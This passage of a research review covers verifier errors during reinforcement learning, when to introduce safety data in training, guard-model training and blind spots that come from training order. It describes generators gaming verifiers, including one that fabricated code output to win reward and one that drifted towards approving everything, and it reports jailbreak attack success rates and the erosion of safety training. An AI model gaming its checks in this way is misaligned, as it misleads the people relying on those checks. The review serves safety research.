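*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in verifiers used for reinforcement learning. It reports that one verifier's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger. The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models judged one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

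The verifier was Qwen2.5-72B, a general model that the researchers prompted to judge solutions but did not train for the task. It rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. These are two different generators, not earlier and later versions of one. The researchers used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so the drop is less likely to come from the stronger model failing on harder problems.

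Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in all three subjects and for nearly all the verifiers. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made basic errors, which are easy to spot. Strong generators were more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

When the generator was strong, GPT-4o improved the results only slightly more than the smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

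False negatives depended more on the problem than on the generator. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve a problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct solution when their own is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrong rejections included such a mistake.

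A verifier trained for its task may hold up better. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tested a verifier of computer programs on errors that were progressively less like those in its training. The verifier rejected 91% of programs with familiar kinds of inserted error, 84% with new kinds, 79% with errors from a generator excluded from training, and 74% with natural mistakes by independent systems. This drop is much smaller, but the test varied the source of the errors, not the strength of a generator, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

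### An index that combines both errors

A verifier can reject more wrong outputs simply by rejecting more of everything. The index *J* corrects for this:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}.$$

Youden's *J* equals the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has a *J* of 0.

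The table applies the index to Zhou and colleagues' figures, assuming that the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions from both generators. The last three rows use measured rates, and the last two come from Gupta and Joshi.

| Verifier and what it judged | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, on Llama-3.1-8B | 90% (assumed) | 68% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, on Qwen3-32B | 90% (assumed) | 17% | 0.07 |
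| Trained program verifier, on independent systems | 78% | 74% | 0.52 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 60.8% | 98% | 0.59 |
| Rule-based answer checker, on competition mathematics | 89.6% | 100% | 0.90 |

The fall in *J* from 0.58 to 0.07 depends partly on the assumed rate at which the verifier accepts correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accepted a larger share of correct solutions from stronger generators. If the rate for Qwen3-32B were 98%, *J* would be 0.15, and the verifier would still have lost about three quarters of its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

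Users might not notice such a loss, because the accepted outputs can become more reliable even as the verifier contributes less. Suppose half of the weaker generator's outputs are correct. At the table's rates, 74% of the outputs the verifier accepts are correct, a gain of 24 percentage points. If 90% of the stronger generator's outputs are correct, 90.7% of its accepted outputs are correct, a gain of only 0.7 points.

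*J* also doesn't show which kind of error a verifier makes. The first and fourth rows have almost the same *J*, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts 32% of wrong outputs and AceMath-7B-RM accepts 2%. That difference matters more than *J* for a safety check.

### Frozen verifiers and self-labelled updates

The simplest schedule is to train a verifier once and freeze it. Chen and Pan (2026) tested this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, using a model that both creates images and scores how well they match a prompt. They trained the image generator to earn high scores from a frozen copy of the scoring part, then checked the scores with three independent models that predict human preferences.

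The frozen verifier's scores initially had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the panel's, but this fell to 0.18 as the generator changed. The verifier's performance on a fixed set of good and bad outputs stayed at 0.812 because its weights had not changed. A developer who retested the verifier only on that fixed set would have missed this decline.

Chen and Pan then trained the generator for five rounds of 2,000 steps, and between rounds they retrained the verifier on current images with its own scores as labels. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each update, but the peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. New images didn't help for long because the labels contained the verifier's existing mistakes. DeepSeek's automatic labelling has a similar limit, since it labels a flawed proof correct if the verifier never detects the flaw.

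The image study is better evidence of decay over time than Zhou and colleagues' comparison, because it follows one generator through training. But the generator was being trained to score well with the verifier, so part of the fall may come from the generator exploiting the verifier's errors rather than from the verifier's training data going out of date. The panel also consists of models, not people.

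A frozen verifier can still be useful when it doesn't control the reward. Wu and Raghunathan trained a generator on feedback from a frozen verifier, but rewarded the generator only when its final answer matched a known correct one. In this design, outdated feedback could slow the generator's training, but it could not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

### Training the generator and verifier together

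Joint training updates the verifier continuously by training it on the generator's current mistakes while the generator is still learning. The main difficulty is finding a source of labels.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, trained one model in both roles without any known answers. For each mathematics problem, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
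2. Acting as verifier, the model judges up to eight solutions that give this answer. If no more than half pass, the system discards the problem.
3. The verifier trains on equal numbers of examples with the most common answer, labelled correct, and the rarest answer, labelled wrong.
4. The model tries to correct solutions that the verifier rejected, and the system updates it on all three tasks.

During training, the share of wrong answers that the smallest model rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed at about 5%. Its *J* therefore rose from about 0.17 to 0.45. When Pan and colleagues froze the verifier, the same model solved 64.6% of a standard set of 500 problems. When both roles trained together, it solved 69.0% on the first attempt and 71.9% after corrections.

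The paper's headline figures for verification are less informative. The model's accuracy at judging its own solutions to those 500 problems rose from 55.8% to 81.2%. But the share of those solutions that were correct also rose, from 53.5% to 69.0%, so a verifier that accepted everything would have improved by 15.5 points. The model's lead over such a verifier grew from about 2 points to 12, so its verification did improve, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

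Joint training can also fail completely. In a comparison system trained without equal numbers of correct and wrong examples, the verifier eventually rejected almost everything, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. That system also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier differently depending on how much the model's answers agree. If agreement is high, the most common answer is probably right, and the system uses it to train the verifier. If agreement is low, the verifier chooses among the candidate answers. In between, the system skips verification because it added almost nothing there. The method raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by an average of 9.8 percentage points over training on majority answers alone.

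The method works as a curriculum because the verifier gets its cleanest labels from problems the generator has nearly mastered and then judges the ones where it is unsure. Both methods still depend on the majority answer, so if the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time, the verifier may learn to accept it. Pan and colleagues' verifier still accepted about half of the wrong answers at the end of training.

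### Trusted labels

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". The system turns each instruction into a checklist, and the same model writes a response and judges each item. The reward depends mainly on the share of items that pass. The method also adds labels from outside this loop.

A model that judges its own responses can raise its reward by writing better ones or by judging more leniently. Without safeguards, the model moved towards approving everything. Dash and colleagues then added three safeguards: a fixed set of judgments with trusted labels, a penalty for accepting items in responses that failed overall, and recent outputs that the model had labelled by repeated voting. The table shows scores on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose responses a program can check.

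| Version | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 73.9% |
| No safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Trusted labels and penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| Trusted labels, penalty and recent outputs | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same, with eight votes per item instead of three | 100 | 77.0% |

The collapse without safeguards is far too large to be chance, but the improvements could be, since two equally good models could differ by about five points on a test of this size. The versions with safeguards trained for only a quarter as long, so the table doesn't show that they would stay stable for 400 steps.

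The same generator did much better with a separate, fixed 20-billion-parameter model as the verifier, reaching 82.4% after 200 steps and 84.2% after 500. So freezing the verifier is not always the worst schedule, and a strong, independent verifier that stays fixed may beat a weaker one that is updated.

Chen and Pan also found that a few outside judgments can help. They let their image verifier change with the generator for 250 steps, then froze it and used the panel's score instead of the verifier's for one image in 16. On two benchmarks, this beat a system that used an outside judge for every image.

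### Keeping old failures in the data

Training only on recent outputs can make a verifier forget how to detect mistakes that the generator no longer makes. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that the usual way of deciding when to update a verifier can cause this problem.

They consider tasks with two requirements. For example, a solution to a word problem may have to put its answer in a box (the format requirement) and get the answer right. One verifier checks only the format. A developer monitors it by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random successful output above a random failed one, counting ties as half. Let *q* be the share of failed outputs that have the right format and fail only because the answer is wrong. Then

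$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where *A*_own measures how well the verifier separates successes from format failures, and *A*_cross how well it separates successes from correctly formatted wrong answers. A perfect format checker has an *A*_own of 1 and an *A*_cross of ½, because format says nothing about whether the answer is right. Its AUC is therefore 1 − *q*/2.

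In the word-problem experiment, training raised the share of outputs with the right format from 42% to 98%, and *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96. A perfect format checker's AUC would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.52, close to guessing. The actual verifier's AUC dropped from 0.92 to 0.51, although the verifier still separated successes from format failures almost perfectly.

A developer who saw this drop might retrain the verifier on fresh outputs, which contain hardly any format failures. If 98% of outputs have the right format, 1,000 of them include about 20 failures. At 99.9%, they include about one. In a test with labelled emotions in text, Cieślak and Łubiński found that a verifier whose training data included only eight failures of a given kind had an AUC of 0.545 for that kind, even though every label was correct.

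Verifiers were also retrained on fresh outputs in an experiment with electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Using labels for overall success made each verifier worse at checking its own requirement in every comparison. The verifiers also did worse on outputs from a generator they had not seen before. Keeping older failures in the training data prevented this decline.

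This is the clearest evidence for replaying old cases. The "replay" in *Soft-SVeRL* is different because it consists of outputs from the current run with the model's own labels. A developer needs recent outputs to teach the verifier about new mistakes, and older failures so that it can still recognise earlier ones. Both need labels that don't come from the verifier alone.

### Why training can tolerate a cheap verifier

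*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) suggests that updating a verifier may matter less than it seems. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using different language models as verifiers to score the answers against lists of criteria. Three leading models then graded the results.

Verifiers that agreed more with the leading models did not always train better generators. On the full set of medical questions, GPT-oss 20B agreed with the leading models more than Grok 4.20 did, but the generator it trained scored 0.37, while Grok's scored 0.46. The generator trained by the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45. Across all the tests, Gemma came within 0.010 of the best verifier on average, and grading with it cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the leading models.

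Models vary in how well they tolerate incorrect rewards during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained with rewards reversed for 40% of questions still solved 72.0% of a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In the same work, another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

Plesner and colleagues also found that very weak verifiers harmed training. When Qwen3 8B served as its own verifier, training left it worse than before, although it agreed with the leading models on the hard medical questions about as well as Gemma 4 26B did. They measured agreement on a fixed set of answers and did not study how the verifiers' errors changed during training.

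Training can tolerate verifier errors because it combines a very large number of verdicts. Suppose a training method uses the verifier with a *J* of 0.07 to compare one correct and one wrong answer to the same problem, and the verifier's errors are random. The verifier accepts only the correct answer in 0.9 × 0.17 = 15.3% of pairs and only the wrong one in 0.1 × 0.83 = 8.3%. In the other pairs, both answers get the same verdict. Over 10,000 pairs, the verifier favors the correct answer about 700 more times than the wrong one, which is enough for a generator to learn from, though slowly. This no longer holds if the generator can learn to trigger the errors.

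A safety check acts on each verdict separately, so errors can't cancel out. If the same verifier had to stop dangerous outputs, it would let through 83 of every 100. Average scores can hide such failures. If one answer in 100 became dangerous and its score fell from 0.45 to 0, the average would drop by 0.0045, less than half the small gap between Gemma and the best verifier.

To show that a safety check works, developers would have to measure false positives on the current generator's outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on those outputs at the start and end of training. The number of labels needed grows as the generator improves. To be 95% confident that a verifier accepts fewer than 1% of wrong outputs, a developer needs to see it reject about 300 wrong outputs without accepting any. Finding that many requires labelling about 3,000 outputs if the generator is wrong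 10% of the time, and about 30,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

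## Where safety training falls in the sequence

A *safety reasoner* is a model trained to reason about whether a request, an answer or an action breaks a stated policy. Some apply the policy to their own answers. Others, called *guard models*, apply it to another system's inputs and outputs, which makes them verifiers.

Behaving safely and judging safety are different skills. A model that always refuses to explain how to pick a lock might still fail to notice that another model's short story explains it. Nearly all the research on when to introduce safety data measures the model's own behaviour, usually by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with.

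Developers can introduce safety data from the start of pretraining, near the end of it (a stage often called *midtraining*), or only afterwards, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Starting early or waiting until afterwards

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison using models with 124 million parameters. A program marked each sentence of the training text as good or bad, and the models learned to write text that would earn the "good" mark. In one test, text was bad if it contained personal information, such as email addresses. The model that saw the marks throughout pretraining produced 0.0013 pieces of personal information per character. The rate was 0.0018 for a model that saw them only in the last half of training, and 0.0023 for one that saw them only in the last tenth.

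These models trained on similar amounts of text, but the first had about ten times as much marked text as the last. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the result is closely tied to the quantity of feedback, so it doesn't show that early feedback works better than the same amount of late feedback.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and changed how harmful text appeared in the pretraining data. They rewrote some of it to explain the dangers, turned the worst of it into refusals and moral lessons, and inserted a warning tag into harmful passages. Before any fine-tuning, the safety-pretrained model had an attack success rate of 11%, compared with 44% for a model with standard pretraining. But it was also trained on more than 100 billion tokens of extra safety material, far more than developers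 normally use in fine-tuning.

### Early and late data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that a small amount of late data can do almost as well as a large amount spread throughout training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data that included synthetic stories and articles in which AI systems behave well. Each model had to choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar risks. Before fine-tuning, the model trained without the synthetic documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had them throughout training.

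Tice and colleagues trained one version on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents throughout training, and another on 0.5 billion, all at the end. After identical fine-tuning, the first version chose the bad action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. They trained each version only once, so the two-point gap may be due to chance.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the starting time directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They reused the materials from *Safety Pretraining*, with models of the same size and 600 billion tokens of training. One model received the safety materials from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before receiving the safety materials. A fourth trained on safe text throughout.

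With ordinary text generation, the models that started safety training at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After further training on mathematics problems, the 20% start did best. The amounts of safety data again differed, with safety materials in use for 600 billion tokens in one model and 240 billion in another. The model with the most safety data wasn't the safest, so Sam and colleagues argue that quantity can't explain the pattern, but quantity alone can produce such a pattern. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) varied the amount of a different kind of safety data from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens, with the base model and procedure fixed, and more data did not always help.

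Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled comparison, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each document's content against a written list of values. They included these comments throughout pretraining for one 3-billion-parameter model and only during midtraining for another. Both models learned from exactly the same tokens, although the second was also given the documents again as context for the comments.

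Adding the comments early worked better than adding them late on questions about the list of values and on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the safety data. On the dilemmas, the early model scored 19 percentage points higher, but the gap was only about four points in a smaller pair of models, which had 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth as much training text. The late model was at least as good at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the comments may strengthen refusals.

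Even with equal amounts of data, the best time to introduce it depends on the behaviour developers want. Late data may be enough for situations close to those in the training documents, while early data may help more in unfamiliar ones. That would fit the small gap Tice and colleagues found, since many of their test questions had matching documents. It doesn't explain why the early model also did better on questions about the values it had trained on.

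### Midtraining or fine-tuning on the same data

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, compared introducing safety data during midtraining with introducing it only in fine-tuning. They had a base model write its own reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests, covering what the user wants, the relevant facts and the likely consequences. A second model removed poor examples. In a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning directly on this reasoning gave an attack success rate of 22.8%. Midtraining on it gave 7.5%, and adding ordinary fine-tuning afterwards lowered the rate to 5.4%.

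Some of that gap may come from how the fine-tuning was done. In another of their experiments, the same base model reached 10.8% after fine-tuning on only about 10,000 examples of its own reasoning, half of them about safety. The larger set should have done at least as well, so its mix of examples or its training settings may have been poor. Midtraining also trains the model to predict the user's request, whereas fine-tuning usually trains it to predict only the answer.

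Safety training can produce robust results even when it starts after pretraining. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of tests, including in subjects outside the training scenarios, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

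### How later training erodes safety

Training on harmless data can make a model less safe. The updates change weights that the model also uses to recognise and refuse harmful requests, and a set of mathematics problems, for example, does not penalise it for refusing less often. LeanAgent's retriever forgot facts about earlier repositories for much the same reason.

Maini and colleagues measured this erosion. After safety fine-tuning, their standard and safety-pretrained models both refused nearly all harmful requests. They then trained both models on the word problems in GSM8K. The standard model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's reached only 20.0%. Testing the models right after safety fine-tuning would not have revealed most of this difference.

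The simplest remedy is to keep some safety examples in the later training. Zhao and colleagues tested this on models of three sizes, using about 10,000 fine-tuning examples each time. The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage, first when half of those examples concerned safety and then when none did. The rows differ in the safety data used in midtraining.

| Safety data in midtraining | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
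|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 v 26.3 | 10.8 v 13.6 | 12.6 v 11.6 |
| From Maini and colleagues | 12.4 v 37.1 | 7.7 v 17.3 | 5.0 v 15.9 |
| From Tice and colleagues | 12.3 v 28.0 | 7.3 v 14.5 | 4.6 v 18.0 |
| From Zhao and colleagues | 8.9 v 11.2 | 5.5 v 7.6 | 3.4 v 5.1 |

Keeping safety examples lowered the attack success rate in eleven of the twelve comparisons, often by more than half. The models' average score on general tests never fell by more than 1.3 points.

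Without those examples, the second and third rows look worse than the first. This doesn't show that earlier safety training did harm, because the fine-tuning data also differed. The models in the first row trained on their own reasoning, while those in the next two trained on another model's. The second row is also a weak test of *Safety Pretraining*, since Zhao and colleagues added only about 2.7 billion tokens of its data to a finished base model.

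The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out safety prompts and rewards lowered the 4-billion-parameter base model's final safety score by 13.2 points, but the midtrained model's by only 1.4 points.

More safety data isn't always better. When the midtraining data contained only harmful requests, the attack success rate fell to zero, but the model refused many harmless ones. The best overall balance came when a quarter of the requests were harmful.

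### Conflicting examples and long reasoning training

Later training can do more damage if it contradicts the earlier lesson. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a 110-billion-parameter model to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The midtraining included 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

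They repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the cheaper crew was chosen against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. This is less surprising than it seems, because those 164 were the only examples that gave evidence about which goal mattered more, and they all favoured saving money.

In conversation, the altered model still explained the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. If guard models behave the same way, asking one to state its policy would not reveal whether it still applies that policy, so developers would have to test it on cases.

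OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found that long reasoning training can also weaken the effect. The experiment used a model about the size of o4-mini and 340 million tokens of the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. One version was trained on documents showing AI systems behaving well, another on documents showing them behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training with no safety content. They still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but not on average in tests where they acted as agents. In conversation, the versions trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. OpenAI suggests that exposure to the subject may have mattered more than how the AI systems in the documents behaved.

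Other work has found more lasting effects. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that models first given documents about different written specifications adopted different values after identical fine-tuning. According to Baines and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about a model's principles improved its behaviour in unfamiliar agent tasks and that the gains could survive reinforcement learning.

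All these experiments measured the models' own behaviour. The best evidence on erosion in verifiers is still Cieślak and Łubiński's work on retraining with and without older failures.

### Vetted sources before the wider internet

Some people propose training a model on carefully vetted sources before it sees the rest of the internet, so that it has good standards for judging what it reads later. Sam and colleagues came closest to testing this when they started models on safe text. A safe-only phase followed by safety materials worked well under ordinary generation, but training only on safe text throughout produced the least safe base model.

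Maini and colleagues found the same problem with permanent filtering. Pretraining only on the safest text raised the attack success rate after mathematics training from 38.8% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never learned to recognise harmful material. Tice and colleagues had better results with filtering. Removing most text about AI cut bad choices from 45% to 31%, though adding good examples helped much more.

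These results favour showing a model harmful material with an explanation over hiding it altogether. They are weaker evidence about the proposal itself. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the text after the safe phase was rewritten and labelled, unlike ordinary internet text. Their filter also selected text for low harm, and a harmless page can be full of factual errors. A direct test would train two models on the same vetted and unvetted text, one with the vetted text first and the other with the two mixed together.

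### Training a guard model in stages

Researchers have long added extra stages when training models to judge. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) added a stage of general preference training between pretraining and the final fine-tuning of a model that ranks answers. The model then needed fewer examples in the final stage and was often more accurate, though it had also trained on more data overall.

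Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in two stages. The guard reads a request and another model's answer, and decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives labelled cases and writes reasoning that leads to the correct labels. This produced about 127,000 examples.
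2. The guard learns by supervised fine-tuning to write such reasoning followed by its verdicts.
3. The guard judges each training case several times. A case counts as hard if some of the verdicts are right and others wrong.
4. Direct preference optimization trains the guard to favour a right verdict, with its reasoning, over a wrong one for the same hard case.

The last stage gives each case a weight of

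$$\alpha = 1+\mathrm{Norm}(k_{\text{wrong}}-k_{\text{right}},\gamma),$$

where *k*_wrong and *k*_right count the wrong and right verdicts, and Norm scales the difference to lie between −γ and γ. If γ is 0.2, the weights run from 0.8 for cases the guard nearly always gets right to 1.2 for those it nearly always gets wrong.

Step 3 leaves out cases that the guard gets wrong every time, because they provide no correct verdict to favour. The second stage therefore concentrates on the guard's occasional errors and misses its consistent ones. Liu and colleagues partly address this by training more guards on different subsets of the data and adding the cases that those guards find hard. But all the guards learned from GPT-4o's reasoning, so they may share some of its mistakes.

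On six tests of harmful requests, the largest guard had an average F1 score of 81.1%. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning scored 78.0%, and Llama Guard 3, an earlier guard of the same size, scored 68.5%. These systems differ in training data as well as training stages, so the comparison doesn't show what each stage contributed.

F1 is also a poor guide to false positives because it combines the share of harmful requests that the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A guard that catches 70% of harmful requests and is correct in 96% of its alarms has an F1 of 81%. A guard that catches 96% and is correct in 70% of its alarms has the same F1, although the first guard misses more than seven times as many harmful requests.

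Later guards have used other methods. *RSafe* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a guard's reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists a multilingual guard trained with a curriculum and a version of GuardReasoner for models that handle images.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, uses a similar sequence for a model's own answers. The model first learns to imitate reasoning that applies a written safety policy to each request, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model, which suggests that the later stages do not fully replace what the model learned in pretraining.

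A written policy may also contain rules that no training example uses. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned on examples that covered only some of the charter's clauses. Their largest model learned those clauses perfectly but followed the others only 53% of the time, even though the midtraining documents had described them. Without those documents, it followed the uncovered clauses 19% of the time. A guard model trained on a policy might have similar gaps, so its examples should cover every rule that matters.

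### What early safety data might do for a judge

None of the experiments on placement trained a guard model, but two parts of the work by Sam and colleagues come close to measuring judgment. One used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell safe text from harmful text. The probe worked best on the model trained on the safety materials from the start, especially when these included the warning tags.

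The other used SafeBeam, a method in which the model in effect checks its own drafts by considering several ways to continue its answer and dropping those most likely to lead to a warning tag. SafeBeam also worked best with an early start, except against attacks that a computer had optimised for each model, where starting at 20% or 60% was better.

So the best time for learning to recognise harm may be earlier than the best time for learning to refuse. The evidence is indirect, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its verdicts. Maini and colleagues also found that tags worked better when they were introduced in pretraining than in instruction tuning. After mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the first model and 30% against the second. But the first model also seems to have been trained on the rewritten text and refusals, so the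 tags may not account for the whole difference.

Minder and colleagues have released the models they trained with early and late comments. Writing those comments is close to a guard's task, since it means judging someone else's text against a list of values. Researchers could fine-tune both models as guards on the same labelled cases, then count how many harmful answers each one accepts right after fine-tuning and again after further training on unrelated work.

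## Finding blind spots that come from training order

Training order is only one possible cause of a blind spot. The training data may have lacked the relevant errors, or the network's random starting weights may have led it to the wrong rule.

### Random and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models with reinforcement learning on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They deliberately added faults to an otherwise exact answer checker. Random faults occurred regardless of the response, while *systematic* faults depended on some feature of it, such as a particular word.

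Moderate random errors delayed training but barely changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Systematic false positives did much more harm. A checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one was accepting almost everything by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an exact checker.

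The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could make performance collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, only stalled training.

Trained verifiers make systematic errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a generator trained against a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. When researchers rephrased the generator's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from wording rather than logic. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the problem statement made little difference to how well reward models picked the best of several solutions. Neither experiment shows where the blind spot came from, because neither varied the order of the verifier's training data.

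### A surface cue learned before the rule

If a verifier can judge its early examples by a surface feature, it may learn that feature before the real rule and go on using it. The closest direct test is *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which trained 270 small neural networks to check whether strings of brackets were balanced. The string (()) is balanced, while ))(( has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. The training data contained no strings like ))((, so a network could get every example right just by counting brackets.

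All the networks scored at least 99% on new strings like those in training. They then classified invalid strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. About a quarter of the networks accepted every one of these strings, and about a tenth rejected at least 90% of them.

Li and colleagues varied the order of the examples and the starting weights separately. The two had similarly large effects, and the largest differences exceeded 90 percentage points. So changing only the order can affect whether a checker has a blind spot, at least in a small network on an artificial task. But all the orders were random shuffles, so the experiment doesn't show what kind of sequence a developer should avoid.

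Some networks judged the unusual strings by an even cruder cue, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They did not do this with ordinary strings, where it would have caused many errors. Many networks seemed to use this cue for a time during training, so Li and colleagues suggest it was left over from early learning. It survived only in single-layer networks trained without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small.

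*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) found a similar split in networks that judge whether two shapes are the same. The networks started from identical pretrained weights, and only the batches of training examples differed between runs. In each of the two best setups, most of the five runs did well on new kinds of shapes, but one or two did much worse.

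Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid a texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then tested the networks on images whose texture belonged to a different object. Networks trained with textures that matched 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance, named 30.5% of the objects correctly. Networks trained with textures that matched 75% of the time named 8.8% correctly and usually named the texture's object instead. These networks were trained on different images, so the result shows that a reliable cue does harm, but not whether seeing it early does.

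Other work shows an effect of timing on the network's internal activity rather than on its errors. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that even after a network had learned several features, the order in which it learned them affected how strongly its activity represented each one. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that training on a hard feature first narrows the gap in representation strength between it and an easy one.

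### Cases that a difficulty filter drops

Many training methods discard cases that the model always gets wrong, as Liu and colleagues did with their guard models. Suppose a verifier judges each case eight times, and training keeps only the cases with mixed verdicts. If the verifier is right half the time on one class of error, the filter keeps 99.2% of those cases. If it is right once in a thousand times on another, the filter keeps 0.8%. The verifier then gets about 124 times as much practice on the first class as on the second, which is its blind spot.

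Training order matters because what the filter removes depends on what the verifier has already learned. If early training makes the verifier confident in a wrong rule, a later filter removes the cases that would correct it, whereas filtering before that stage would have kept them. This follows from how the filters work, but nobody seems to have tested whether it produces blind spots in practice.

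Turning off the filter isn't always enough. Gupta and Joshi note that a common form of reinforcement learning gets no signal from a case when all the responses to it earn the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct verdict would still provide a signal. People should check a sample of the discarded cases for wrong labels before adding them back.

### Errors that never come up

A training sequence can also miss some class of error entirely, just as the conjecturer stays in one cluster of theorems. Adding the missing cases later may not fix the problem.

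Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Some models never saw a statement that related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Yang and Park fine-tuned such a model on the missing relations, then tested whether it could learn a new task within each group of cities and apply it across both. None of 25 runs scored above the level they counted as failure.

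Only 62 of 278 models that saw mixed statements throughout training passed the same threshold, which makes the comparison less striking. The missing relations also came late, in fine-tuning that was only about a tenth as long as pretraining. The model therefore had much less practice on them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

### Skills that later training removes

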